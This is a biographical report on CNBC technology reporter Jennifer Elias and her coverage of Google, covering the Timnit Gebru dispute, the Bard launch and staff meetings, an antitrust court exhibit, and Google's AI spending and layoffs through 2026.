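# Jennifer Elias: career as a CNBC technology reporter covering Google

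## From freelance reporting to the Alphabet beat, 2012–2021

Jennifer Elias is a technology reporter whom the American business news network CNBC hired to cover Google's parent company, Alphabet. She had previously worked in local business journalism, writing about executives and workplaces. Over the following years, her coverage grew to include Google's internal disputes over AI and its competition with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

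### Education and early work

Elias graduated from San Jose State University in 2012 with a bachelor's degree in journalism. Most public information about her first jobs comes from Roush (2016), *Silicon Valley Biz Journal hires new tech writer*. She spent a year as community manager at Blackhawk Network, a gift card company, and worked as a digital intern at NBC Universal. She also wrote briefly about fashion, interviewing people in Los Angeles and at New York Fashion Week. Roush gave no dates for these jobs, so she may have held some of them as a student.

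Elias began reporting on technology as a freelancer. In the three years before February 2016, she wrote for Forbes, Fast Company, The Hollywood Reporter and the Silicon Valley Business Journal, which then hired her as a technology reporter. CNBC later also listed Bloomberg and ESPN among her freelance clients.

Jay Yarow, the executive editor of CNBC Digital, told staff that Elias was joining as a technology reporter in San Francisco and would cover Alphabet. His announcement is available on Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. In it, he also introduced another technology reporter, Lauren Feiner, but didn't name a company for her to cover. Yarow wrote that at the Business Journal, Elias had covered executive moves, workforce issues and culture in the technology industry.

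The announcement gives a weekday but no date. Its position among the site's other posts suggests mid-2019. Yarow's remark that Feiner had been at CNBC "since October" is consistent with that estimate but does not establish the year. If the estimate is right, Elias spent a little over three years at the Business Journal.

Yarow did not explain why CNBC assigned her to Alphabet, but her earlier reporting seems to have prepared her for it. She had spent three years covering who was leaving a company and how the people who stayed felt about it, and much of the news about Google in 2019 concerned its workplace. About 20,000 employees had walked out in the fall of 2018 over the company's generous treatment of executives accused of sexual harassment, according to Fortune (2019), and a handful had quit over work for the US military and a censored search engine for China. During 2019 Google hired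 IRI Consultants, a firm that advises employers on resisting union organizing, and fired four employees for what it called violations of its data security policies.

### All-hands meetings, Dory and Memegen

Google also had an unusual amount of internal argument for a reporter to find, most of it in writing. Three institutions produced it.

At Google, an all-hands meeting is a company-wide meeting where executives answer employees' questions. Google calls these meetings TGIF, although it often held them on Thursdays. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) described them as monthly in *Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings*.

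Dory is Google's internal forum where employees submit questions for executives and vote on them. According to Google's published instructions for using it at events, employees can vote questions up or down, add comments, and sort the list to see the top questions. This puts pressure on speakers because the audience can see which questions they skip. At some events, organizers review each question before others can see it and may reject it if it is off topic or contains confidential information. By August 2024, Google had moved to an AI-based system for fielding questions ahead of its all-hands meetings, and employees said it gave leaders an easy out, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

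Memegen, short for "meme generator", is less formal. Two Google engineers, Colin McMillen and Jonathan Feinberg, created the message board in October 2010, according to the New York Times reporting in WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud*. Employees choose or upload a picture, type a caption over it and post it under their work user names, often to mock management. For most of the board's history, votes moved memes up or down the page. Employees also used it during all-hands meetings to comment live on what executives were saying. Christopher Fong, a former Google partnerships manager, recalled people posting what they were "thinking, but embarrassed or afraid to say".

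Dory questions are useful to outside reporters because a high vote count shows that many employees endorsed a written statement, whereas an interview with an unhappy engineer gives one person's view and the press office gives the company's. The executive's reply at the meeting is also useful because the company did not prepare it for the press. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) draws on top-rated Dory questions and on audio that CNBC obtained. Memegen material still reaches reporters too. 404 Media (2026) saw a copy of a May 2026 meme that mocked the AI products at Google's annual developer conference.

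Evidence from these forums has weaknesses. Outsiders cannot browse them and see only what an employee chooses to pass on. Only employees who care enough vote, and they can coordinate their votes. In February 2024 Google's moderators called coordinated down-voting on Memegen a "bullying tactic", and the company began removing the down-vote. The boards also never represented all staff. In 2019 Fortune found the size of the employee rebellion hard to measure, and quoted a worker who had posted that colleagues wanted to get on with their jobs without facing new outrage every few days.

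Google was already tightening its rules on internal discussion when Elias arrived. In 2019 it issued community guidelines that discouraged political argument, and it assigned an employee moderator to every message board. Gallagher (2019) reported in *Some employees chafe as Google's new internal rules take hold* that some staff thought the rules resembled censorship. A quarrel over Google's hiring of Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff to US homeland security secretary Kirstjen Nielsen, was an early test of the rules.

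### The Gebru dispute

AI ethics became a major Google story on December 2, 2020, when Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of the company's Ethical AI team, wrote on Twitter that Google had fired her. If Elias started covering Alphabet in mid-2019, as estimated, she had been on the beat for about a year and a half by then. No known article on the dispute carries her byline. Other outlets obtained the documents central to the story.

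Gebru was already well known for co-writing a study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of color, and for co-founding the group Black in AI. Her dispute with Google was over a newer paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, which she wrote with other Google researchers and Emily M. Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, AI systems that learn from text to predict and produce language. Bender gave a draft to a reporter, and MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarized the paper's four main concerns.

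The first was carbon emissions from training. The draft relied on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which estimated that training one model with a method called neural architecture search would emit the equivalent of 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly the lifetime emissions of five American cars. For BERT, the model behind Google's search engine, the estimate was 1,438 pounds, close to one round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. The environmental case therefore depended heavily on the training method.

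"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that nobody could properly audit collections of text so large, and that they would include racist and sexist language while barely representing people with little presence online. It argued that building ever larger models took money and effort away from work on smaller, carefully chosen data sets and on systems that might actually understand language. It also warned that fluent text fools people. One of its examples of the harm was a 2017 Facebook translation that turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" and led to his arrest.

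All of this was relevant to Google's business. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, the design that both BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3 use, and Google was already using BERT in search.

Google and Gebru gave different accounts of how the company handled the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published each side's main email: Gebru's to an internal mailing list, Brain Women and Allies, and one to staff from Jeff Dean, then the head of Google AI. Dean wrote that reviewers received the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for comments. A later review found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out recent research on making models more efficient and less biased.

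Gebru described a different sequence, in which she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, sent a draft to more than 30 researchers, and for two months heard nothing from PR and policy except requests for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by November 27. She said the criticisms were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, and that she could not find out who had written it.

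The two versions are partly compatible, since Gebru could have warned the PR staff early and still filed for formal review late. Dean's complaint about missing research is harder to assess. The draft had 128 references and mentioned work on shrinking models and measuring their bias, but described that work as insufficient. "Ignored" is therefore too strong, though a long bibliography can still omit the newest results. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

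Dean and Gebru disagreed about whether she had resigned. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it, according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher* (2020). Gebru responded with conditions, including that Google identify everyone Dean had consulted, and said she would work out a date for leaving if Google refused. Dean wrote that the company accepted her resignation. Gebru said she was fired, though she later clarified that nobody at Google had told her so explicitly, according to CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase*. By her account, Google ended her employment immediately because of the mailing-list email, which it judged inconsistent with what it expects of a manager. In that email, she had urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing.

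So both sides agree that Gebru had made staying conditional. But she wanted to negotiate a last day after her vacation, and Google chose the date without her and closed her account before she got back. "Resignation" is an awkward word for that, even if she was the first to raise the possibility of leaving.

By mid-morning on December 4, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting her, according to Kahn (2020) in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. MIT Technology Review soon reported more than 1,400 signers from Google and 1,900 others. The signers wanted Dean and the other decision-makers to explain the review to the Ethical AI team, as well as a public commitment to academic freedom.

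Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to all employees on December 9. Axios obtained the memo and first reported it, according to its *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). Pichai apologized that the episode had "seeded doubts" among staff about their place at the company, and promised a review that would consider "de-escalation strategies", among other things. Gebru took that phrase as casting her as an angry Black woman. CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) quoted tweets in which she also pointed out that Pichai had apologized for the effect of her departure, not for what Google had done to her.

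A week later, Gebru's former team sent Pichai and other managers a list of demands. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and CNN Business confirmed it with its own copy. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) lists demands including an apology from Dean and Megan Kacholia, a vice president, Kacholia's removal from the team's chain of command, and an offer to Gebru of a more senior job than the one she had lost. The researchers also wrote that their work had to be free to contest Google's short-term interests, which was the underlying issue in the argument about deadlines and references.

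Google instead reorganized its responsible-AI teams on February 18, 2021, putting them under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who would report to Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021). She took over ten teams, including the Ethical AI team. Croak was a prominent engineer who had done pioneering work on internet telephony, but she had no background in AI ethics. Bloomberg had the news of her appointment the night before the staff did.

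Dean announced the results of the review the next day in a memo that Axios again reported first. CNN Business also obtained the memo, and its story, which KTVZ ran as *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*, describes the changes. Human resources staff would review sensitive departures, and Google would more than double the staff who work on retaining employees and clarify how it handles sensitive research papers. It would also tie part of the pay of executives at vice-president level and above to diversity goals, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean apologized for a lack of sensitivity, though not to Gebru directly. Google would not disclose what the investigation had found, so the questions about her resignation and the paper remained unresolved.

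Gebru replied that Google was now adopting some of the things it had fired her for requesting, but was still holding nobody accountable. By then, her former co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, had been locked out of her company email for weeks. A source told Axios that Mitchell had used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google said it was investigating Mitchell for downloading many files and sharing them outside the company. On the day of Dean's memo, Mitchell wrote on Twitter that Google had fired her too (Fortune, 2021).

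## ChatGPT, Bard and a court exhibit, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Google employees soon wanted to know why Google had no comparable public product. CNBC reported on that argument as it took place in Google's all-hands meetings and on its message boards. Outlets that summarized CNBC's December and February stories credited CNBC without naming a reporter. Elias has the byline on the March 3, 2023 story, which the US government later made an exhibit in an antitrust case against Google.

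### The December 2022 meeting

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but the public could try it only in structured demonstrations through an app called AI Test Kitchen. At an all-hands meeting roughly a week after ChatGPT became popular, employees asked whether Google was losing its edge to less cautious startups. Pichai and Dean answered that Google had more to lose than the startups did, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, a summary of CNBC's report. If a Google chatbot invented facts or produced hateful text, people might begin to doubt Google's other products, including search.

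Dean was especially concerned about bias, toxicity and safety in AI systems for search, and said some competing models would "make stuff up" when they were unsure of an answer. But he said Google wanted to feature language models prominently in its products, instead of keeping them "under the covers, which is where we've been using them to date".

The reputational argument for waiting works only until millions of people are using a competitor's chatbot, because then having nothing to show can also damage a company's reputation. Google's leaders seem to have recognized this quickly. In the same month, they declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and became more willing to take risks, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg News. It is unclear whether they did so before or after the all-hands meeting.

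### The Bard announcement

Google announced Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on Monday, February 6, 2023, but was offering it only to "trusted testers". Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was due to present a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology, the next day. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, had already reported Microsoft's plan on January 4, and Microsoft invited one of the site's journalists to the event on February 2, according to the publication's *Alternative facts?*.

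In an advertisement for Bard, the chatbot then wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Twitter users pointed out that an older telescope had taken it. Dean had already warned staff about chatbots making things up. Alphabet's share price dropped almost 9% after the announcement.

CNBC reported that employees on Memegen, Google's internal meme board, were calling the Bard announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley", according to Business Insider India's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023). One heavily upvoted meme showed a serious-looking Pichai with the text "Dear Sundar, the Bard launch and the layoffs were rushed, botched, and myopic" and asked him to return to thinking long term. Another showed a bird covering its face, with the caption "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated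 the market's fear about us". A third showed a burning dumpster with Google's logo, according to Android Authority's *Google employees are apparently very unhappy with Bard and Sundar Pichai* (2023).

These memes are good evidence that employees were angry, but they don't reliably show how many objected to Bard in particular. Google had just carried out a large round of layoffs, and the most popular meme attacked both the layoffs and Bard's launch in one sentence, so an employee angry about the layoffs could have voted for it without having any view on chatbots.

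Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, publicly conceded part of the criticism the following week. He said Google had hesitated to put Bard into a product because it wasn't "really ready", according to a CNBC report cited in Tan's *Google didn't think its Bard AI was 'really ready' for a product*.

Elias reported that executives also urged every employee to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers, and spoke of a "great responsibility to get it right". Rewritten answers can give a model better examples to learn from, but they don't give it a way to check facts, a problem employees raised at the next company-wide meeting.

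### The all-hands meeting of March 2, 2023

The meeting on Thursday, March 2 was Google's first all-hands since the Memegen protests. Elias published her account the next afternoon. Most of the top-rated questions on Dory, the forum where employees vote on what to ask, were about Google's priorities for Bard.

One employee wrote that Bard and ChatGPT were "large language models, not knowledge models", great at producing text that sounded human but bad at making sure it was factual. The employee asked why their first big application should be search, which is about finding true information.

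The question concerned a real technical difficulty. When a model predicts text, a false sentence about a telescope can be as plausible a continuation as a true one. Gebru and her co-authors had raised a similar concern in 2020, but this time the objection came through Google's own question system and got enough votes to reach the executives.

Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Bard, replied at his first all-hands, "I just want to be very clear: Bard is not search." He described it as an experiment and a "creative companion" for exploring ideas, but immediately conceded that "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search."

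That concession leaves the employee's objection standing, because if people ask Bard factual questions anyway, its errors will mislead them whatever Google calls the product. Krawczyk described some measures for those people. Google had built a feature for internal use called "Search It", and was trying to get better at generating related search queries and at telling users how confident Bard was. Users would also see a "view other drafts" tab, which he said was meant to steer them away from search-like results. Seeing several different answers to one question gives a person some reason to doubt all of them. Krawczyk said Google already had a product for anyone who wanted to go further with a search, and "it's called search".

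Elizabeth Reid, then a vice president of engineering for search, agreed that Bard was separate. She pointed out that Google had long used language models, including BERT and MUM, in its search engine. She said the company wanted to keep experimenting while preserving "the heart of what search is".

Another top-rated question for Pichai was what else Bard could be used for, given that employees had been helping with search and rewriting answers. He did not list other uses, but said it was important to acknowledge that Bard was experimental and that such products had limitations. He said Google was letting people converse with a language model that would improve as more of them used it, which he called a "virtuous cycle".

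In the most pointed question, an employee wrote that the February demonstration had been "demoralizing" and had sent the stock "into a nosedive", and asked for candid thoughts on what had gone wrong. Pichai passed the question to Krawczyk, who said that such questions could be fair but that Bard "has not launched". Krawczyk blamed some of the reaction on timing, saying that Google had held an event about search in the same week as Microsoft's and that this could cause "challenges around the external perception". He did not explain how the error had got into the advertisement or who had approved it.

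Pichai then said Google announced Bard when it did because it had decided to give the product to outside testers, which meant news of it could leak, and Google wanted to describe it in its own words first. That is a plausible reason to publish a blog post early, but it doesn't explain why the outside testing had to begin that week.

When another employee wrote that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", Pichai laughed and said he disagreed with the premise. He said Google had worked on AI for a long time and spent more on AI research and development than any other company. Spending and experience are relevant to whether Google could build a good chatbot, but the employee had questioned whether it knew what the chatbot was for. Pichai partly accepted that criticism, telling the employee "you are right" in the sense that Google had to stay focused on users.

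In the last major question, an employee asked why Google had lost so many of the researchers named on a paper about a prominent AI architecture. Elias did not identify the paper, but it was probably the one on the Transformer. Dean answered that AI was a "super-competitive field" and that people with AI skills were in high demand. He said Google still had two of the world's best AI research teams, and its researchers could publish papers as well as work on products with millions of users. Pichai added that Google was in talks to hire some of the world's best machine-learning researchers and engineers. Demand explains why other companies made offers to the researchers, but neither man said why so many had accepted.

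### Sourcing and the "pivot"

In the article, Elias quoted the executives from audio of the meeting that CNBC had obtained, so their words do not depend on an employee's memory. CNBC had also seen the question about language models on Dory, and someone read the question about the demonstration aloud at the meeting. Elias called several questions "top-rated" but gave no vote counts, so readers cannot tell how many people supported them.

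Several employees, who asked not to be named because they weren't authorized to speak, told CNBC that the executives' inconsistent answers had increased the confusion. Their comments don't establish how many people left the meeting confused.

A Google spokesperson did not immediately respond to CNBC. Fortune covered the story about two hours after it appeared, in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), which reported that Google declined to comment to the magazine. The article attributed the quotations to CNBC's audio, so it does not independently confirm them.

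The article's main interpretation was that Google appeared to be "pivoting" away from Bard as a search service. The audio shows that Krawczyk and Reid separated Bard from search on March 2, and Elias had some evidence that this was a change from Google's earlier intentions. In its February announcement, Google had promised to bring its latest AI advances into its products, "starting with Search". That same week, Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of search, showed new examples of Bard's uses at a search event in Paris. CNBC had also reported that Google was testing designs for its search home page with Bard built in.

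Google may not have changed its mind, since it could put language models into search and also release a separate chatbot. The sentence in the announcement referred to "AI advancements", which need not mean Bard, and Reid's answer about BERT and MUM drew the same distinction. Later events fit this reading fairly well. Google released Bard to the public later in March as a separate product, and by October it was offering some users an AI-powered version of search under a different name, the Search Generative Experience.

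The home-page designs are harder to explain, though companies test many designs they never use. On balance, the evidence is strong that Google changed how it described Bard, but weaker that it changed its plans. Elias hedged the claim with "appear" and "appeared", and attributed it partly to employees and memes. Either way, employees had good reason to be confused, because Google had introduced Bard the same week it held an event about search.

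The executives defended Bard by arguing that critics were judging an experiment as if it were a finished product. They were right that the public could not yet use Bard in early March. Employees, and sometimes Elias, called the February announcement a "launch", but only selected testers had access. Pichai also promised that when Bard launched, Google would make clear that it was experimental.

According to Canadian HR Reporter, an employee later told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the flaws of new products if the company called them "experiments". Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled her own team's risk assessment in March, shortly before Bard's public release. She and other senior leaders approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers, according to Windows Central's *Google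 reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. The claim about forgiveness rests on one unnamed person, and even if it is true, Google may also have sincerely regarded Bard as experimental.

### Exhibit UPX2070 and Raghavan's testimony

Elias's article reappeared that fall as exhibit UPX2070 in the government's search antitrust case. The Justice Department and a group of states accused Google of illegally dominating online search, partly by paying every year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Google paid $26 billion for this in 2021. Judge Amit Mehta heard the case in Washington without a jury.

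The government raised chatbots at the trial because it needed to show harm to consumers, and delayed innovation is one such harm. According to *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023), the Justice Department argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI but had held it back for fear of losing its search monopoly. Its main evidence was that Google released its own AI tools within months of Microsoft entering the race. Similar arguments had worked in the case that broke up AT&T in the 1980s.

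In late October 2023, Raghavan testified that Google had felt it was "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users "because of concerns about factuality and toxicity". The company was gradually developing it "behind the covers". Even in October, he said, the Search Generative Experience was available only to users in the United States, India and Japan who opted in, and it carried a disclaimer about its limitations. He thought people had come to expect magic from language models and that "the magic isn't quite there yet".

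His account closely matches what Dean had told employees ten months earlier, including the image of the covers. The match helps Google because Dean was answering his own staff, not a lawyer. It doesn't help much, though, because the lawsuit was already two years old when Dean spoke, and the executives had reason to expect their remarks to reach reporters.

Raghavan testified about responsibility to users. Pichai and Dean had also talked about that in December, but they had added that a bad chatbot could damage trust in Google's existing products, of which search was the most important. Protecting the reputation of search and protecting a search monopoly are both reasons to hold a chatbot back, and both would weaken once a competitor released one, so the speed of Google's response can't show which mattered more. Alba and Nylen also noted that Raghavan's modesty about AI contradicted what Google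 was telling investors.

Both sides could use Elias's article. Government lawyers could cite the employees who called the announcement rushed and a knee-jerk reaction, or Krawczyk sending people with search questions back to Google's search engine. Google's lawyers could cite the Dory question about unreliable facts, in which an employee raised the same concern about factuality as Raghavan.

How the government used the article is uncertain. It appears among the government exhibits on the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023). That list gives each document's title and the date the department posted it, November 4, 2023, but includes no rulings on admission or names of witnesses. Most of the other exhibits are internal emails and presentations, while this one is a printout of a web page. A headline beside the article, about crowds breaking into UN warehouses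 in Gaza, dates the printout to about the end of October 2023. Its page numbers begin with "USDOJ", which suggests that the government supplied it rather than getting it from Google's files.

Reid is the most likely witness, given the timing. She testified for Google on November 1, and government lawyer David Dahlquist suggested to her that Google had "rushed" Bard out in response to Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn't Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023). Elias had quoted both Reid and employees who used that word. The department posted several exhibits from the October 31 session two days later, so a November 4 posting is also consistent with a document from November 1 or 2. But none of this shows that Dahlquist showed Reid the article, and Pichai, whom Elias also quoted, had testified on October 30, according to the U.S. District Court for the District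 of Columbia's *United States of America, et al., vs. Google, LLC* (2023).

Reid acknowledged in court that Bard had given a wrong answer at its unveiling but denied that Google had rushed it. She said that Microsoft's announcement had also contained several errors and that the technology was very new. Her comparison is fair on errors, but it doesn't show that Google didn't rush, since both companies could have. Danny Goodwin, Search Engine Land's editorial director, found her denial impossible to believe because Google had made its announcement less than a day before Microsoft's event.

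It is unclear whether Mehta admitted UPX2070 into evidence. The exhibit is absent from the indexes of three transcripts from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia: *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for the afternoon of October 26, when Raghavan was testifying; *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for the afternoon of October 31; and *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 34* (2023), from November 3. None of these sessions includes Reid's testimony. Even if Mehta admitted the exhibit, that would not mean the court had vouched for Elias's reporting. A news article is usually hearsay when a lawyer offers it to prove the events it describes, but a lawyer can still show it to a witness and ask about it.

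Mehta ruled on August 5, 2024. He found Google liable for maintaining monopolies in general search and in search text advertising, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

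## AI spending, job cuts and pressure on staff, 2024–2026

In January 2024, Pichai told Google's staff to expect more job cuts, according to a memo that CNBC saw and Fortune (2024) confirmed. He wrote that "we have to make tough choices" to create capacity for investment in AI. Some teams would lose jobs through what he called "removing layers to simplify execution and drive velocity", but he said the cuts would not affect every team or match the scale of the 2023 layoffs.

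After that memo, CNBC's stories about Google's AI race often also covered costs and jobs. Fortune and Search Engine Land summarized several of the 2024 stories, crediting CNBC without naming a reporter.

### Costs and urgency in 2024

In April, CNBC saw another memo, in which chief financial officer Ruth Porat told Google's finance staff about a restructuring that would affect their teams worldwide. She wrote that the technology industry was in a "tremendous platform shift with AI" and said goodbye to "talented teammates". Google planned to centralize operations in hubs in Atlanta, Chicago, Mexico City, Bangalore and Dublin, according to *How Google is harnessing AI to manage talent and cut costs* (Estrada, 2024). The company did not confirm how many finance jobs it was cutting.

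The memo could mean that AI would do some of the finance work, or that Google wanted to spend less on finance and more on AI. The second reading fits the evidence better. Google's spokesperson told Estrada that the company was investing in its biggest priorities and removing layers, and gathering work into regional hubs doesn't require AI. Niccolo de Masi, chair of the research firm Futurum Group, expected large companies to replace some bookkeepers with machine learning. But he called AI "a net job creator" and compared it to ATMs and Excel, which he said had greatly increased employment in finance.

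Google was also becoming more willing to release AI products that made mistakes. In 2024 it launched AI Overviews, which put AI-written answers in search results. Some of these answers recommended eating rocks or cooking with glue. CNBC reported that Liz Reid, by then the head of search, told an all-hands meeting that Google shouldn't "hold back features just because there might be occasional problems". She wanted staff to take risks "thoughtfully", test extensively and report any problem they saw, according to Goodwin in *Head of Google Search*. She also said that however much red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) Google did, it would need to do more.

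Reid said one technical lesson was that Google now had to understand the quality of each passage as well as the page or site as a whole. Readers can notice a joke when a traditional search engine links them to the page containing it, but an AI system that extracts the joke may present it as advice.

Pichai and Dean had defended Google's caution in December 2022. Reid accepted that errors would reach the public and promised to fix them as they appeared. Google said that some screenshots of bad answers were fake, and that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy.

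CNBC obtained audio of a Google strategy meeting held on December 18, 2024. Pichai repeatedly urged employees to "stay scrappy" and said Google had to "move faster as a company", according to Ma (2024), in *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and ‘stay scrappy’*. He said getting more consumers to use the Gemini app would be "our biggest focus next year" and admitted that Google still had to "close the gap" there. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, promised that Gemini would get a "turbo charge".

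Pichai also attributed the pressure from regulators to technology's growing effect on society. That may explain some of the scrutiny, but it omits Mehta's ruling against Google four months earlier.

### The AI tool for staff questions

In April 2024, Google replaced Dory for its company-wide meetings with an AI tool called Ask, which combines several employees' questions and summarizes them. Employees can still read the original questions but can vote only on the summaries, which executives then respond to, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Business Insider.

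In March 2023, Elias could quote top-rated questions, and her readers knew that other employees had voted for those words. Under Ask, employees would vote for the software's wording instead. If several people complained that a demonstration had been "demoralizing", the software might summarize their complaints as a question about what Google had learned from it, which an executive could answer fully without addressing morale. A reporter with a recording could then quote the answer accurately, but it would be the answer to a milder question. An employee could still pass on the original questions, but without vote counts to show how much support they had.

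Several employees told Business Insider that Ask was softening questions. One thought executives were trying to keep "damaging context and questions" from a larger audience. Google's spokesperson denied that Ask softened questions, saying it reduced repetition and executives still faced direct questions on tough issues. The spokesperson said that fewer than 1% of employees had asked a question at these meetings in 2023, and that twice as many were asking and voting after Ask arrived.

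Higher participation is a benefit, though doubling such a small share still leaves almost everyone out. It also doesn't resolve the complaint about wording. Neither side published a set of original questions beside their summaries, which would be the best evidence.

In the summer of 2025, Google eliminated more than a third of the managers who oversaw small teams, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). CNBC obtained audio of an all-hands meeting at which employees pressed executives about job security and "internal barriers". Brian Welle, a vice president who works on staff data and performance, told them that Google had "35% fewer managers, with fewer direct reports". Gill (2026), in *Google Cuts 35% Of Small-Team Managers In Efficiency Push*, explained that the figure covered only managers of fewer than three people. Welle's statement doesn't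 show how many of those managers left Google.

Ask followed earlier changes that had also made these meetings less open. Google once held them weekly, then every other week. In 2019, after a wave of employee activism, Pichai made them monthly and said they would focus on "product and business strategy". One employee told Business Insider that the phrasing hardly mattered because executives had been dodging questions for years. Krawczyk's incomplete answer about the Bard demonstration in March 2023 gives that claim some support.

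### Doubling serving capacity every six months

Elias again covered an all-hands meeting in November 2025, in a story about the computing that Google's AI products needed. Amin Vahdat, the vice president in charge of Google's AI infrastructure, spoke to staff on November 6. According to Gizmodo's *Google Exec Claims Company Needs to Double Its AI Serving Capacity*, CNBC obtained his presentation, which included a slide on "AI compute demand" stating that Google "must double every 6 months…. the next 1000x in 4-5 years".

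Doubling every six months would multiply Google's capacity by 256 in four years and by 1,024 in five. The slide's two figures therefore agree only at the five-year end of its range. To grow a thousandfold in four years, Google would have to double its capacity about every 4.8 months.

CNBC first reported that Google had to double its "compute" capacity, but later changed "compute" to "serving". Serving capacity is the computing capacity used to run AI models for users, while compute also includes the chips that train new models. Google's spokesperson told Gizmodo that the original headline "read as if" Google were doubling its number of chips or its megawatts of electricity. The spokesperson said Vahdat had not described a capital buildout "of anything approaching the magnitude suggested".

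CNBC's first wording had a basis, because Vahdat's slide used the word "compute" and Google's spokesperson spoke of needing "significantly more computing capacity". But many readers would have taken the headline to mean twice as many chips every six months, which the evidence doesn't support.

A company can increase its serving capacity faster than it buys hardware. For example, if a new chip handles twice as many requests as the one it replaces, and engineers halve the computation each request needs, the company can serve four times as many requests with the same number of chips. Google cited its Ironwood chips as one source of such improvements, according to Fortune.

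The target therefore doesn't show how much Google planned to spend. Vahdat told staff that Google was "going to spend a lot", although its job was "not to outspend the competition, necessarily". He wanted 1,000 times more capability, computing and storage networking "for essentially the same cost" and, increasingly, the same power. Given the slide, he more likely meant 1,000 times what Google had then, although Gizmodo added in brackets that he meant 1,000 times more than competitors. If the total cost stayed level, each unit of capacity would have to become 99.9% cheaper. Vahdat admitted that this "won't be easy". Google said it would combine efficiency with new investment but didn't say how much of the growth would come from each.

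Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at Futurum Equities, thought Google could probably keep up the pace, helped by its large budget and its own chips. He told Fortune that the main limits were power, cooling, network bandwidth and the time it takes to build data centers. He also saw "unmet demand sitting in backlog" as evidence against the fears of an AI bubble that had helped push down stock indexes that week. A backlog does suggest that Google was building for real demand, but it doesn't show whether users will pay enough to cover the cost of serving them, especially for products that Google offers free.

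According to Telecomlive's *‘You can’t rest…’* (2025), Pichai addressed similar worries among employees about an AI bubble at a November all-hands, apparently the same one. He also warned that 2026 would be "intense" because of competition and pressure to meet cloud computing demand.

The serving-capacity story is the latest that a source credits to Elias by name. Ben's Bites, a news aggregator, lists it under "Jennifer Elias / CNBC" and keeps the original "compute" wording. Fortune covered the story on November 23, which places her at CNBC that month. It is less certain where she worked in 2026. No later byline has turned up, but that is weak evidence that she left, because other outlets often credit CNBC without naming the reporter.

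### Contracts, layoffs and the DeepMind reorganization in 2026

At the start of 2026, Google asked its sales organization, the Global Business Organization (GBO), to commit to AI or consider leaving. "Every GBO employee must be all in on embracing AI", chief business officer Philipp Schindler wrote in an email. He offered a voluntary exit program to anyone "not enjoying the pace". Business Insider reported the email, according to Mathrubhumi's *Google offers voluntary exit packages to GBO employees*.

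Other employees objected to Google's government work. By February 6, more than 900 had signed a petition asking the company to cut ties with the US Department of Homeland Security over mass deportations, according to Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026). In late April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers urged Pichai in a letter to refuse classified military work, according to organizers quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes".

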